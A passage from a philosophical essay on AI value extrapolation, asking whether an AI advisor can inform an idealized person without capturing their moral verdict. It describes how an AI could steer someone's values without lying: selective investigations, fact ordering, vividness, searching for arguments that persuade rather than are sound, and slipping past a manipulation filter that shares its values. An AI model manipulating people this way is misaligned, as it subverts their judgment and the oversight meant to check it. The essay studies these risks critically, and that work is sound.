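If the forecast is exact, Fred ends at 20 at every weight short of full deference. The loop is then harmless, because the advisor is only giving Fred's own opinion back to him. The verdict also does well on half of the swap test. If we replace Fred with someone whose own judgment is 40, the verdict rises by exactly 20 points. In the averaging model, the advisor's view gradually swamped the differences between people.

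An inexact forecast can do a lot of damage. If Fred gives the advisor's forecast of 40 a weight of 0.9 and his own view of 20 a weight of 0.1, he arrives at 38. Anyone who audited the advisor would find its forecast within 2 points of the truth, but Fred is now 18 points away from where he would have been without it.

The error could easily come from the advisor's values, which would make this a case of advisor capture even though the advisor is trying only to predict. An advisor that is fond of cows might aim 2 points too high when predicting Fred, and one that finds them tedious might aim 2 points too low. At a weight of 0.9, the first leaves Fred at 38 and the second leaves him at 2. A 4-point difference between the errors of two excellent forecasters becomes a 36-point difference between the verdicts.

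The formula fails at full deference because it divides by zero. Fred concludes whatever number the advisor names, so a forecast of 5 and a forecast of 95 would both be exact. Accuracy therefore gives the advisor no reason to prefer one number to another, and the advisor in effect chooses Fred's verdict. If there is any error, no verdict is consistent, because the advisor can't name a number 2 points above Fred's verdict when his verdict is the number it names.

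The advisor could instead proceed step by step, as Yudkowsky suggests for wisdom, and issue a new forecast each time Fred moves. At a weight of 0.5, Fred goes from 20 to 21, then to 21.5, and soon settles near 22. At 0.9, he reaches about 32 after ten rounds and continues toward 38. At full deference, he climbs 2 points a round until he reaches the top of the scale. Step-by-step evaluation therefore settles in the first two cases, but it doesn't remove the error that the loop has magnified.

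A better repair is for the advisor to forecast what Fred would conclude if he never heard the forecast, which puts the steps in a workable order. With the same error, the advisor forecasts 22, and Fred ends up between 20 and 22 however much he defers, so a small error stays small. But Fred learns nothing new about cows from such a forecast, and at best it saves him the time he would have spent thinking.

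### Checking the advisor with judgment it has formed

Even if the steps run in a sensible order, Fred may want to know whether the advisor deserves his trust. *Reliabilism Leveled* (Vogel 2000) describes a driver called Roxanne who believes whatever her petrol gauge shows, though she has no evidence that it works. When the gauge reads full, she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is correct. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. She seems to have learned nothing about the gauge's reliability, because she never checked the tank any other way.

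Vogel's example is an objection to reliabilism, roughly the view that you know something if a reliable process led you to believe it. If the gauge happens to be reliable, each of Roxanne's steps seems to give her knowledge. In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen argues that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable. But if people must check every source first, they will need another source to check it with, and they may never gain any knowledge.

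Fred can make the same mistake as Roxanne. The advisor teaches him twenty moral claims. Later he grades the advisor by his own moral judgment and gives it twenty out of twenty. He would have given the same score to an advisor that had taught him the opposite, so the score is no evidence about which advisor he has. Fred's mistake is harder to spot than Roxanne's because she reads the same needle twice within a few seconds, while he may have had months of conversation between learning the claims and grading the advisor. By then, the judgment he uses feels like his own.

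Roxanne could also put a dipstick in the tank. Sarah McGrath (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise*, points out that we have no comparable independent check on who is reliable about controversial moral questions. Michael Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, argues that people who need a moral expert's advice on a hard question can't tell whether the advice is correct, because anyone who could tell wouldn't need it.

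Fred can reject some advisors, such as one that recommends torturing people for amusement. But an advisor that puts cows at 90 and one that puts them at 10 could both pass that test, and he wanted help with the questions it doesn't settle. He could also compare the advisor's claims with the opinions he held before they spoke. Agreement would be some evidence that the advisor is right, because it had no part in forming those opinions. But he was hoping to improve them, so when the advisor contradicts them, he can't easily tell whether it is correcting or misleading him.

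All of us are in this position to some extent, because we assess our upbringing with the judgment it gave us. But most children have several teachers who disagree, and later they meet people who learned something else. An idealized person with a single advisor may never hear a second opinion.

Kawall offers material for a different defence in answering critics who doubt that ordinary people could ever know what an ideal observer would approve of. He replies that most epistemologists no longer think knowledge requires certainty, or knowing that you know. On a reliabilist view, knowledge requires only that our judgments are reliable. So if the advisor is reliable about value, Fred can know that eating cows is wrong without being able to show it. Perhaps he can, but the builders have to decide whether a superintelligence should act on his verdict, and for that they still need to know whether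 the advisor is reliable.

Another possible defence comes from Wright's treatment of intentions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. People are usually right about what they intend, except when they deceive themselves. Wright can't simply add "and she isn't deceiving herself" to his conditions, because that works like "whatever it takes". He proposes that we presume people aren't deceiving themselves until we have evidence that they are. We might presume in the same way that the advisor is sound. But the presumption is safe with intentions because self-deception tends to show in what people do. If Fred says he intends to give up beef but orders steak every night, we have evidence that he is deceiving himself. A captured Fred says that cows matter and orders the lentils. His conduct fits his words, so it gives us no evidence that the advisor is unsound, even if it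 is.

### If the AI already knows, why ask the person?

Telling Fred, the idealized person, the AI's moral conclusions and then asking for his verdict seems pointless whether or not the AI knows what is good. If it knows and didn't need Fred to find out, its builders could have it act on that knowledge, and asking Fred looks like a formality. If it doesn't know, it has no moral conclusions worth giving him.

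According to Arbital, you can't just tell an AI to compute what is "right", because "you need to put an actual computable question in there, not a word". This is a problem for people who would happily do without Fred and let a superintelligence work out what is right for itself. Builders who could state such a question without mentioning any person might not need Fred, though this leaves aside whether moral truth is independent of people at all. But Arbital proposes extrapolated volition as the question, and an AI that gets its moral answers by extrapolating Fred has none to give him beforehand.

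Even if the AI's moral answers are accurate, the builders may not know that, so Fred may be useful as a check. Suppose the AI gets 90% of yes-or-no moral questions right, Fred gets 70% right on his own, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, the AI is right about 95% of the time. When they disagree, it is right about 79% of the time, so the builders know where to be careful. If Fred copies the AI, they always agree and the AI is right 90% of the time, the same as without him. Fred can therefore be a worse judge than the AI and still be worth asking, but only if he answers before he hears the AI's answer.

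Fred might also have a right to decide, which would be a reason to ask him even if the AI learned nothing from his answer. One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. A surgeon who knows which operation is best still asks for the patient's consent, but we would give little weight to that consent if the surgeon had produced it by changing what the patient cared about.

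An AI with no moral knowledge may still know what Fred would conclude, and so have conclusions to supply, contrary to what the other half of the dilemma assumes. Kawall observes that we can predict how a bat will react if we have a good method of prediction, even though we lack echolocation, and that we can likewise anticipate an ideal observer's reactions without sharing its standpoint. An AI could be indifferent to cows and still predict correctly that Fred would come to care about them. Yudkowsky seems to have had an AI of this sort in mind. When a questioner worried that a majority might override an inalienable right, he answered that the Friendly AI would have to ask the person who perceives the right, because "it isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it".

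This reply works if the AI finishes the extrapolation before it reports the result. It can then tell the present Fred that after more thought he would give up beef, and he learns something about himself. If the AI gives the same report to the idealized Fred while he is still making up his mind, it is back in the forecasting loop. So the AI has to work out his conclusion from material that doesn't already contain it. The obvious candidate is the non-ethical facts, which Firth allowed his observer.

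## Would it help to supply only facts?

Builders who want Fred's verdict to be his own could turn Firth's restriction into a rule for the AI. Under this rule, the AI may tell Fred anything about how the world is, but nothing about what is good, bad, right or wrong. It can describe a slaughterhouse or a cow's nervous system, but Fred makes all the value judgments himself.

The rule treats every question like the one about the diamond. Someone who cares about cows and someone who doesn't can hear the same facts and reach different verdicts, as the swap test requires. Yudkowsky describes extrapolation similarly in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post that compares his proposal with the philosophers' theories. If the AI can separate what a man ultimately values from what he believes, it can replace his beliefs with its own, leave his values alone and recompute his decision.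 A man about to drink bleach because he thinks it's water would then decide not to drink it.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt worked out a detailed version of the idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace "good" with something people could test, and proposed "rationally desired". To find out whether a desire is rational, the person puts it through what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, this means repeatedly confronting the desire with relevant information, in an "ideally vivid way" and at an appropriate time. The desire is rational if it would survive the process, or if the process would produce it. Velleman (1988) repeats Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive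 psychotherapy, which he can do without a therapist by reflecting on the available information.

Brandt also rules out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside reward or punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. According to Sennett, Brandt thought each of these could bring values into the process along with the facts.

Fred might decide that eating cows is wrong just because a superintelligent advisor thinks so. Brandt's ban on prestige stops him from deferring in this way, although he still has to trust the advisor about nervous systems. The ban on evaluative language stops the advisor from telling Fred the conclusion, or from implying it in a description by calling the slaughterhouse a disgrace. Brandt also excludes reward and punishment, because if the advisor praised Fred every time he refused a steak, he might lose his taste for steak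 without learning anything about cows. Deep relaxation is excluded too, because it might lead Fred to accept a suggestion that he would question if he were alert.

Brandt accepts that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no amount of information would change them, and he counts these desires as rational. Sennett objects that, by this definition, an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his job, family and friends could have a rational desire to drink. This result is partly an advantage here, because a desire that no fact can change is safe from an advisor who supplies only facts, though it looks like a serious fault in a definition of rationality. Norman Daniels suggested using stronger techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. In an extrapolation, the AI would probably decide which desires those are, so its values would again influence the result.

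### Choosing what to find out

An advisor who states only facts still has to choose which facts to look for. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow show how much this choice can influence a decision. They imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30%, so without more evidence she would acquit everybody. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out but must report the result truthfully.

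His best choice is a test that always flags a guilty defendant and flags an innocent one 3 times in 7. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the test flags all of them along with 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge sees 60 flagged defendants, knows that half are guilty, and convicts all 60.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| A test that is never wrong | 30 | 100 |
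| The prosecutor's test | 60 | 70 |

The judge is rational and knows exactly how the test works, but she does no better than if she had acquitted everyone, getting 70 cases right either way. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would have if the test had simply revealed the truth.

He can't do better than this, because the judge's beliefs after the test have to average 30%, where she started, just as Fred's guess had to match the average of the reports he expected. If her belief ended up at 50% or above for more than 60% of the defendants, the average would be over 30%.

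Fred can be in the judge's position. Suppose he will give up beef if he thinks it at least 50% likely that cattle dread slaughter, and he now thinks it 30% likely. (The figures in this and the later examples about Fred are invented.) An advisor who wants him to give up beef runs a study of stress hormones. The study is certain to find raised levels if cattle feel dread, and has a 3 in 7 chance of finding them if they don't. This gives Fred a 60% chance of giving up beef. An advisor who likes beef doesn't investigate, and Fred keeps eating it. An advisor who only wants him to know the truth settles the question, which gives him a 30% chance of giving up beef.

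None of these advisors says anything false or evaluative, but swapping one for another moves the chance that Fred gives up beef from 0% to 60%. By the swap test, the verdict depends considerably on the advisor's values. It also depends on Fred's values. If he wanted to be 80% sure before changing his diet, no study could raise the chance that he changed it above 37.5%, and if he didn't care about dread, the study would have no effect. In the averaging model, by contrast, an advisor could bring anyone as close to its own view as it liked.

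So a fact-only rule can limit the advisor's influence, but the limit depends on Fred understanding the study as well as the judge understands her test. If he takes raised hormone levels as proof of dread, the advisor has more than a 60% chance of persuading him. The calculation also covers only one question. An advisor that teaches Fred about all of morality chooses from thousands of questions, and one that cares more about cows than fish might investigate the feelings of cows in great detail and never investigate those of fish.

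### Making the advisor tell everything

A superintelligence may already know the answers, in which case it doesn't need to run studies and can keep quiet about the facts it dislikes. The obvious remedy is to require it to tell Fred everything. Economists have found that a suspicious listener can sometimes learn everything without such a rule. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can withhold information about a product but can't lie about it, because buyers can verify whatever they are told. If buyers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, the seller ends up revealing everything.

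Suppose the advisor wants Fred to give up beef and knows how strongly cattle dread slaughter, on a scale from 0 to 10. It can prove the number to him or say nothing. Fred finds all eleven numbers equally likely. If he took silence to mean the average, which is 5, an advisor that knew the number was higher would do better to reveal it. Silence would then mean a number from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5, so an advisor with a 3, 4 or 5 would reveal it too. By the same reasoning, the advisor would reveal a 2 and then a 1, until silence could only mean 0. Fred learns the number in every case, although the advisor would have preferred to hide most of them.

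This depends on several conditions. Fred must be able to verify what the advisor tells him. He must know that the advisor has the information, because otherwise its silence might only mean ignorance. He must also know which way it wants to push him, and be sceptical enough to treat its silence as evidence against going that way. Finally, telling him must be no burden to the advisor.

A superintelligence probably has the information, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Fred may only be able to check a claim about a cow's inner life with instruments that the advisor designed. He may also not know what the advisor wants, and so not know how to interpret its silence. He should read silence as a 0 if the advisor wants to protect cows, but as a 10 if it wants people to eat beef. If Fred knew the advisor's values well enough to tell which, he would already be much less exposed to capture.

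The builders could avoid relying on Fred's suspicion by requiring full disclosure in the extrapolation procedure, but they would still have to find out whether the AI complied. Disclosure also wouldn't have helped the judge, because the prosecutor hid nothing from her. He told her how the test worked and what it found, and influenced her only by choosing that test over a better one. To prevent this, the builders would have to require the advisor to investigate everything, or at least everything that matters, and people with different values will disagree about what matters.

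### Order, format and vividness

Even if the advisor knows every fact about cattle and tells Fred all of them, it has to put them in some order and some form. Velleman's objection to Brandt's definition is that what people want after considering the facts may depend on how they represent them. For example, the professor could think of his new commute as 45 minutes each way, or picture himself sitting behind a lorry every morning for twenty years. Both may be accurate, but he might take the job if he thinks of the commute one way and turn it down if he thinks of it the other way.

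To see how the order of facts can matter, suppose Fred learns 20 true facts about beef. He starts at 20 on the scale of concern for cows. Ten of the facts each move him a fifth of the way from his current position towards 100, and the other ten each move him a fifth of the way towards 0.

| Order of the same 20 facts | Where Fred ends |
|---|---|
| All the facts for cows, then all those against | 9.8 |
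| Alternating, ending with one against | 44.2 |
| Alternating, ending with one for | 55.1 |
| All the facts against, then all those for | 89.5 |

This Fred gives far too much weight to whatever he heard last. A perfectly rational listener would draw the same factual conclusions from the 20 facts in any order, and the builders could make the idealized Fred do the same. But rules for updating beliefs don't determine how much he should care about what he believes. He can know exactly how many cattle a slaughterhouse kills in a year and still be unmoved until he sees a photograph.

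Brandt's requirement of ideal vividness is meant to deal with this, but it isn't clear what the ideal is. A vivid film of heart surgery might put Fred off an operation he needs, so more vividness isn't always better. Giving every fact the same vividness doesn't work either. Suppose stunning fails for three cattle in a hundred. The advisor could show Fred one film about this, or one for each animal. It could balance these with one film about a farmer who would go bankrupt, or add one about each of his children. The advisor has to decide how to count the facts before it can treat them equally, and the facts themselves don't determine how to count them.

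Sennett questions whether vividness, repetition and timing belong in a process that is supposed to work by information alone. Understanding a fact doesn't normally require hearing it many times at well-chosen moments. He admits these conditions seem more innocent than prestige or reward, but he thinks Brandt gives no good reason for keeping them and excluding the rest. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter in a longer critique, makes the stronger charge that Brandt confuses conditioning with rational deliberation. If an advisor shows Fred the same film before every dinner for a year, Fred may well stop wanting beef, but this looks more like training than learning.

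Sennett adds that desires respond to many things besides information, including drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis. So if a desire changes when someone confronts it with facts, that doesn't show the facts gave a reason for the change. They may have worked as a drug does. A rule requiring only that the advisor's statements be true and free of evaluation would allow both kinds of change.

Yudkowsky's comment suggests a way to avoid the problem. If the AI replaces Fred's beliefs directly and recomputes his decision, nobody has to show him films or choose an order. But the AI must first find the part of Fred that counts as his values, and Yudkowsky expects an accurate model of human decisions to be a "highly messy structure". This hardly matters in the bleach case, because the man wants water however one describes the glass. But if Fred cares about cattle when he pictures them and not when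 he reads statistics, an accurate model of him contains both reactions. The AI would have to decide which reaction expresses his values and which is a distortion, and its decision may reflect its own values.

### Can one person take in all the facts?

Philosophers have also criticized the idea of "full information" itself. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the ideal-advisor approach is unworkable. Yudkowsky's procedure faces some of the same difficulties.

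As crazy88 and a co-author summarize it, Sobel thinks that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. If Fred has spent forty years as a cattle farmer, he won't experience life as a Buddhist monk the way someone raised to it would. The best remedy Sobel can find is amnesia. Fred would live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life from a different outlook may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive him mad.

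The fully informed Fred may also change his mind over time, producing a series of idealized Freds who give conflicting advice. Picking one seems arbitrary, and an advisor that decides when Fred has learned enough also decides which Fred we hear. Sobel's last worry is that after experiencing such perfection, Fred might think his ordinary self so limited that he would be better off dead, much as we might view our own future after severe brain damage.

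Loeb largely agrees with Sobel and adds practical worries, for instance that it would take several lifetimes to learn enough. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, the blogger gwern replies that these critics keep treating the ideal judge as an ordinary human being, and that a sufficiently powerful mind wouldn't run out of time or go mad. This may be true, but the more we change Fred to help him cope, the less we learn about Fred from his verdict. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations we idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Fred may treasure an evening with an old friend partly because he won't have many more of them, and a Fred who had lived a thousand lifetimes might not understand why it mattered.

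Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a fundamental difficulty for the fact-only rule. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To fully grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, she would need to empathize with them. If she has no empathy, her idealized version must have a capacity she lacks, and Rosati doubts that she has any reason to care what that version of her wants.

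The same goes for Fred and the cow. The advisor can tell him that the animal is afraid, and he can believe it while feeling nothing. If full information includes a vivid grasp of what the fear is like, the AI may have to give him some sympathy with animals first. That would give him a new concern, though the builders would call it supplying a fact. An advisor that thought sympathy with animals was a sentimental weakness could say that Fred had fully understood the fact without it.

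Rosati also doubts that one person could fully appreciate very different lives, such as one of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. She thinks anyone who could would have to be so adaptable that they had no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks she shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments don't apply to a more modest theory, which requires people to know only as much as they can.

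Anton Tupa, whose thesis gwern summarizes, offers another reply for the other side. He argues that someone can judge a life without taking up its point of view, because knowing what an experience is like isn't evaluative in any important way. Yudkowsky similarly says that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking more was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that craving as a reason to give him any. His present values should judge the experience from outside. That seems right for heroin, but it is less clear for a cow's fear, because a person who has felt something like it may have learned what was at stake, which a judge who stays outside may miss. Neither rule suits every case, so the AI needs some way to decide which experiences teach Fred something and which merely corrupt him.

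In their post, crazy88 and their co-author suggest that the AI could divide the work among many simulated versions of Fred, each with a different life, who would vote and bargain in a kind of parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. No single Fred would have to live every life or lose his memory. They acknowledge that no member could then compare his own life with all the others, and that the outcome may depend on who gets a seat. If most of the possible lives drove Fred mad, for instance, a randomly selected parliament would be mostly madmen. So even if an advisor no longer chose which facts Fred learns, it might still affect the outcome by choosing which versions of him take part.

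### Words such as "cruel"

The rule also assumes that the builders can separate facts from evaluations, but ordinary language often combines them. If the advisor calls a method of slaughter cruel, it tells Fred roughly that the method causes serious pain which the people using it enjoy or don't bother to prevent, and it also condemns the method. Philosophers often call such ideas "thick" concepts, a term that Bernard Williams made popular in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Other examples are "brave", "treacherous" and "humane".

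R. M. Hare thought that "cruel" has a descriptive meaning and a separate prescriptive one, and that someone could state the first without the second. If he is right, the advisor can describe the method without condemning it. The advisor would tell Fred how much pain the method causes, how long the pain lasts and what it would cost to prevent, and let him decide whether that is cruel.

John McDowell and others have doubted that this is always possible. Causing pain isn't enough to make an act cruel, since dentists cause pain without being cruel. Adding that the pain must be unnecessary doesn't settle which acts are cruel, because people disagree about what is necessary. Someone who thinks cheap beef is worth a good deal of animal pain will call much of that pain necessary. To apply the word "cruel" to new cases as other people do, one may need to understand what they object to when they use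 it. If so, no neutral description picks out exactly the cruel acts, and an advisor that avoids the word will leave something out.

Plain words can also mislead. An advisor could report that a plant "processed 400 units" or that workers "killed 400 animals, some of them while conscious", and a filter that removed moral vocabulary would let both through. If the filter also removed words such as "pain" and "fear", because most people hear them as bad news, Fred would lose facts he needs. Whoever sets the filter has to decide which of a word's associations count as facts. An AI that gives no weight to animal suffering could sincerely regard "units" as the neutral term.

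### What the rule stops and what it leaves

A fact-only rule stops direct moral testimony. Fred can't come to believe that eating cows is wrong merely because the advisor said so, and two advisors who put cows at 90 and at 10 can't just give him their numbers. If he has no concern for animals and the AI leaves his sympathies alone, perhaps no list of facts would bring him anywhere near 90. This improves on a procedure that gives the idealized person everything the AI believes.

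The AI advisor still chooses which facts to present and how to present them, and its model of Fred makes this more dangerous than it would be with a human teacher. A teacher learns how a pupil responds by trying things, while the AI can predict Fred's response to every version of the lesson before he hears any of them. Twenty facts can be presented in about 2.4 quintillion orders, even before the AI chooses between words and pictures, and it needs only one version that leads Fred to the conclusion it has chosen.

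Even an honest advisor that wanted to give Fred a fair picture would have to decide what was fair. If it cared about cows, it would probably think the three in a hundred that are not successfully stunned deserve more than a line in a table.

The rule also has a drawback. Read strictly, it would stop the advisor from pointing out that Fred's reasons for not eating dogs apply equally well to cows. Brandt allowed logic as well as facts, and most builders would want to do the same, because extrapolation is partly meant to let the idealized person hear more arguments.

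## Can good arguments be told apart from effective persuasion?

If the advisor may argue with Fred as well as inform him, the builders need a rule about which arguments to allow. Arbital would allow only valid arguments, and uses "conditions that we would endorse" to separate them from arguments that merely change our minds. The standard therefore comes from Fred himself, who might say, for instance, that an argument shouldn't work by frightening him, flattering him or keeping him awake until he agrees.

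The difference between good arguments and effective persuasion causes little trouble between friends. A friend who wants to talk Fred out of eating beef tries whatever comes to mind, and most of it will be recognisable as a reason. An AI that searches for anything that would make Fred give up beef would count Arbital's spinning, brain-hacking pattern as a success, along with a good point about pain, because both would change his mind. It could do this without wishing him any harm.

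The builders could exclude the pattern by allowing only sentences, but that would still allow threats. They also can't define a valid argument as one that would persuade any intelligent mind. Arbital rejects this idea with the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine can follow a moral argument without any mistake in its reasoning and still go on making paperclips. So whether an argument persuades someone doesn't show whether it is good.

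### Searching for the argument that works

Suppose the AI considers only plainly worded arguments that look sound to Fred. Say there are 1,000 of them, of which 900 are sound and 100 have a flaw he can't see (the numbers are invented). If the AI picks one at random, the chance of a flaw is 10%. If it picks one that would change his mind, the chance depends on whether sound or flawed arguments change his mind more often.

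| Sound arguments that would change his mind | Flawed arguments that would change his mind | Chance that an effective argument is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (180 arguments) | 1% (1 argument) | 0.6% |
| 5% (45 arguments) | 5% (5 arguments) | 10% |
| 1% (9 arguments) | 20% (20 arguments) | 69% |

In the first row, searching for effective arguments is a good way to find sound ones, which is what we would hope for with a careful thinker. The last row is also possible, because a sound argument can move Fred only as far as its reasons justify and must include awkward qualifications that a flawed argument can omit. If the good reasons on both sides are modest, an argument that moves Fred from 20 to 90 in an afternoon has probably moved him further than they justify. Fred can't tell which row he is in, because all 1,000 arguments look sound to him.

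*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a small search of this kind on real people. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with AI chatbots and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after. In some conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source chatbots, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial chatbots, it raised the persuasive effect by only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

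The second model's loss of accuracy looks like a by-product of a search that favoured replies with more factual claims. Nobody told the model to prefer falsehoods, and they don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers instructed one chatbot to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. So a search for effective arguments can make replies less accurate even if false claims don't make them more persuasive. A superintelligence could search through millions of replies instead of the dozen or so considered here.

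### Tests for a good argument

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Arbital presumably means something broader by "valid", but an AI could at least check for validity in this sense. That would settle very little. Someone could argue that it is wrong to cause serious pain for a slightly nicer dinner, that eating beef does so, and that eating beef is therefore wrong. Someone else could argue that we can wrong only creatures that can owe us something in return, that cows can't, and that we therefore don't wrong cows by eating them. Both arguments are valid, but they rest on different premises, including moral claims of the kind the AI was meant to learn about from Fred.

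The AI could use only premises that Fred already accepts. But like most people, he has some beliefs that conflict. He may think that pain matters equally whoever feels it, that nobody should cause serious pain for a nicer dinner, and that his own dinners are fine. Once he knows what happens to cattle, a valid argument can show that these beliefs conflict, but not which one he should give up. He could stop eating beef, or decide that pain matters less in cows. If the AI can predict how he would react to every way of presenting the conflict, it can influence which he does. Requiring strict validity would also exclude the analogies and examples that most moral arguments depend on.

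The AI could instead count an argument as good if Fred is glad, after hearing it, that he heard it. But an influence strong enough to change his mind about cows may also change his mind about the influence itself. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post on whether anyone can define manipulation, points out that a brainwashed person would be very happy, in hindsight, to have been brainwashed. If Fred later says that he let himself be bullied, something probably went wrong, but we learn little if he is grateful.

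According to that post, the judgment should come beforehand. Suppose the AI asks the present Fred whether he agrees to hear arguments that will make him give up beef. He may refuse, as a man who grew up despising his neighbours might refuse to attend a dinner that would lead him to like them. If Fred refuses, he will block the kind of learning that extrapolation is meant to provide.

It would be better to ask Fred about methods. He might allow arguments if he can check every step, is well rested when he hears them, and has time to look for replies. These conditions would rule out a lot, including the spinning pattern. But Fred can only guard against tricks he can think of, and a large enough search could find an argument that meets all his conditions and exploits a weakness he has never heard of. Arbital uses the conditions Fred *would* endorse, so perhaps a wiser Fred should write them.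 But the AI would need the wiser Fred's conditions before it could use arguments to make him wiser, which is the "flongy" problem again.

Another test is to compare Fred's verdict with the one he would have reached undisturbed. According to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Max Harms proposed a stopgap of this kind in 2024, which would penalize an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms admits that he can't formally separate good counsel from manipulation, and that his rule would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. The post also considers a more generous test, which uses what the person would eventually work out alone, given unlimited time and good conditions. Influence would count as counsel if it moved him towards that conclusion and as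 manipulation if it moved him away. But unlimited reflection may not lead to a definite conclusion, and the person might go mad before reaching one.

Extrapolation makes good arguments even harder to tell apart from effective persuasion. If the AI can work out what Fred would conclude alone, it can report that, and he doesn't need an advisor. If it can't, it can't compare the advised verdict with the one he would have reached alone. It could instead compare the verdict with what he would think after one year alone, but a difference would show only that the advisor had influenced him, not whether it had taught or misled him.

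### Can a filter recognise manipulation?

The builders might not need a definition if they had a filter that recognised manipulation. A commenter on an AI safety forum has argued that detecting it takes about as much skill as manipulating someone. If an attacker writes many messages and sends Fred the one it expects to mislead him most, an equally capable filter can make the same prediction and warn Fred or block the message. A subtler attacker might send only messages that a sincere person could write, always choosing the one that pushes Fred hardest towards 90. After a few of these, the filter should spot that Fred's errors keep going in the same direction.

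This works best if the filter can detect Fred's errors. The other person in the discussion was worried about a conversation that looks like a normal one about ethics but that an AI has optimised to lead the listener to a chosen conclusion. The AI might rely on a philosophical mistake that neither the listener nor his filter can detect. The filter would detect Fred moving towards 90, but a series of good arguments could also move him there. The filter also lacks the attacker's information about which other arguments were considered and discarded.

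The builders of an extrapolation might use the same AI as both advisor and filter, or two AIs with similar training. The filter would then share the advisor's values. If both put the right level of concern for cows at 90, the filter might not look very hard for the flaw in a bad argument for 90. A filter that put it at 10 would look harder, but it would probably also object to some good arguments for 90.

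### Is "manipulation" a well-defined idea?

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* suggests that these tests fail because the everyday idea of manipulation is confused. Suppose Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We say Bob manipulated Ahmed because we trace the action to Bob's free choice and not to Ahmed's. On this account, that reasoning treats a free choice as uncaused, although real choices have causes such as hunger, upbringing and recent conversations. The better an AI can predict people, the less use it will have for the idea of an uncaused choice, and so for any idea of manipulation that depends on it.

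People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. The author worries that an AI could do the same. If it wanted to follow social norms, avoid manipulating anyone and make paperclips, it might gradually shift the norms in favour of paperclips while thinking of this as helpful advice.

One natural reply is that an advisor should give people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. The author thinks this matches our intuitions quite well but would make the AI a poor teacher. To explain something difficult, the AI has to notice where the pupil is confused and look for an explanation that works, so it has to care what he ends up believing. His beliefs are hard to separate from his desires, so an advisor that wants Fred to understand a cow's fear could choose the same explanation as one that wants him to stop eating beef.

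One commenter is more hopeful, suggesting that there may be a natural notion of non-manipulation that any advanced AI would have to discover. The commenter argues that a mind that solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones needs some way to stop the part working on one problem from overwriting the goals of the other parts. The author doubts that minds have such separate parts, and nobody has yet said what this notion of non-manipulation would be.

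The point about causes seems to prove too much, though. A pocket calculator's answers have causes, but they still depend on the sum when we press its keys, which they wouldn't if we held a magnet to its circuits. Fred's verdict can likewise have causes and still depend on whether the argument was good. We could test this by giving him the same argument with a flaw in it, or the conclusion with no argument. If that would have convinced him just as much, the quality of the argument wasn't what convinced him. Someone has to know which version has the flaw, so this test can't settle hard moral questions, but psychologists have tried it in easier cases.

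### Do people notice the influence?

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment on moral advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers then showed each participant one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents and analysed the answers of the 767 who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was.

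In the bridge case, most people thought pushing the stranger was right if the advice favoured it and wrong if it didn't, even when they knew the advice came from ChatGPT. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so this is one half of a swap test, with similar people getting advice from advisors who disagreed.

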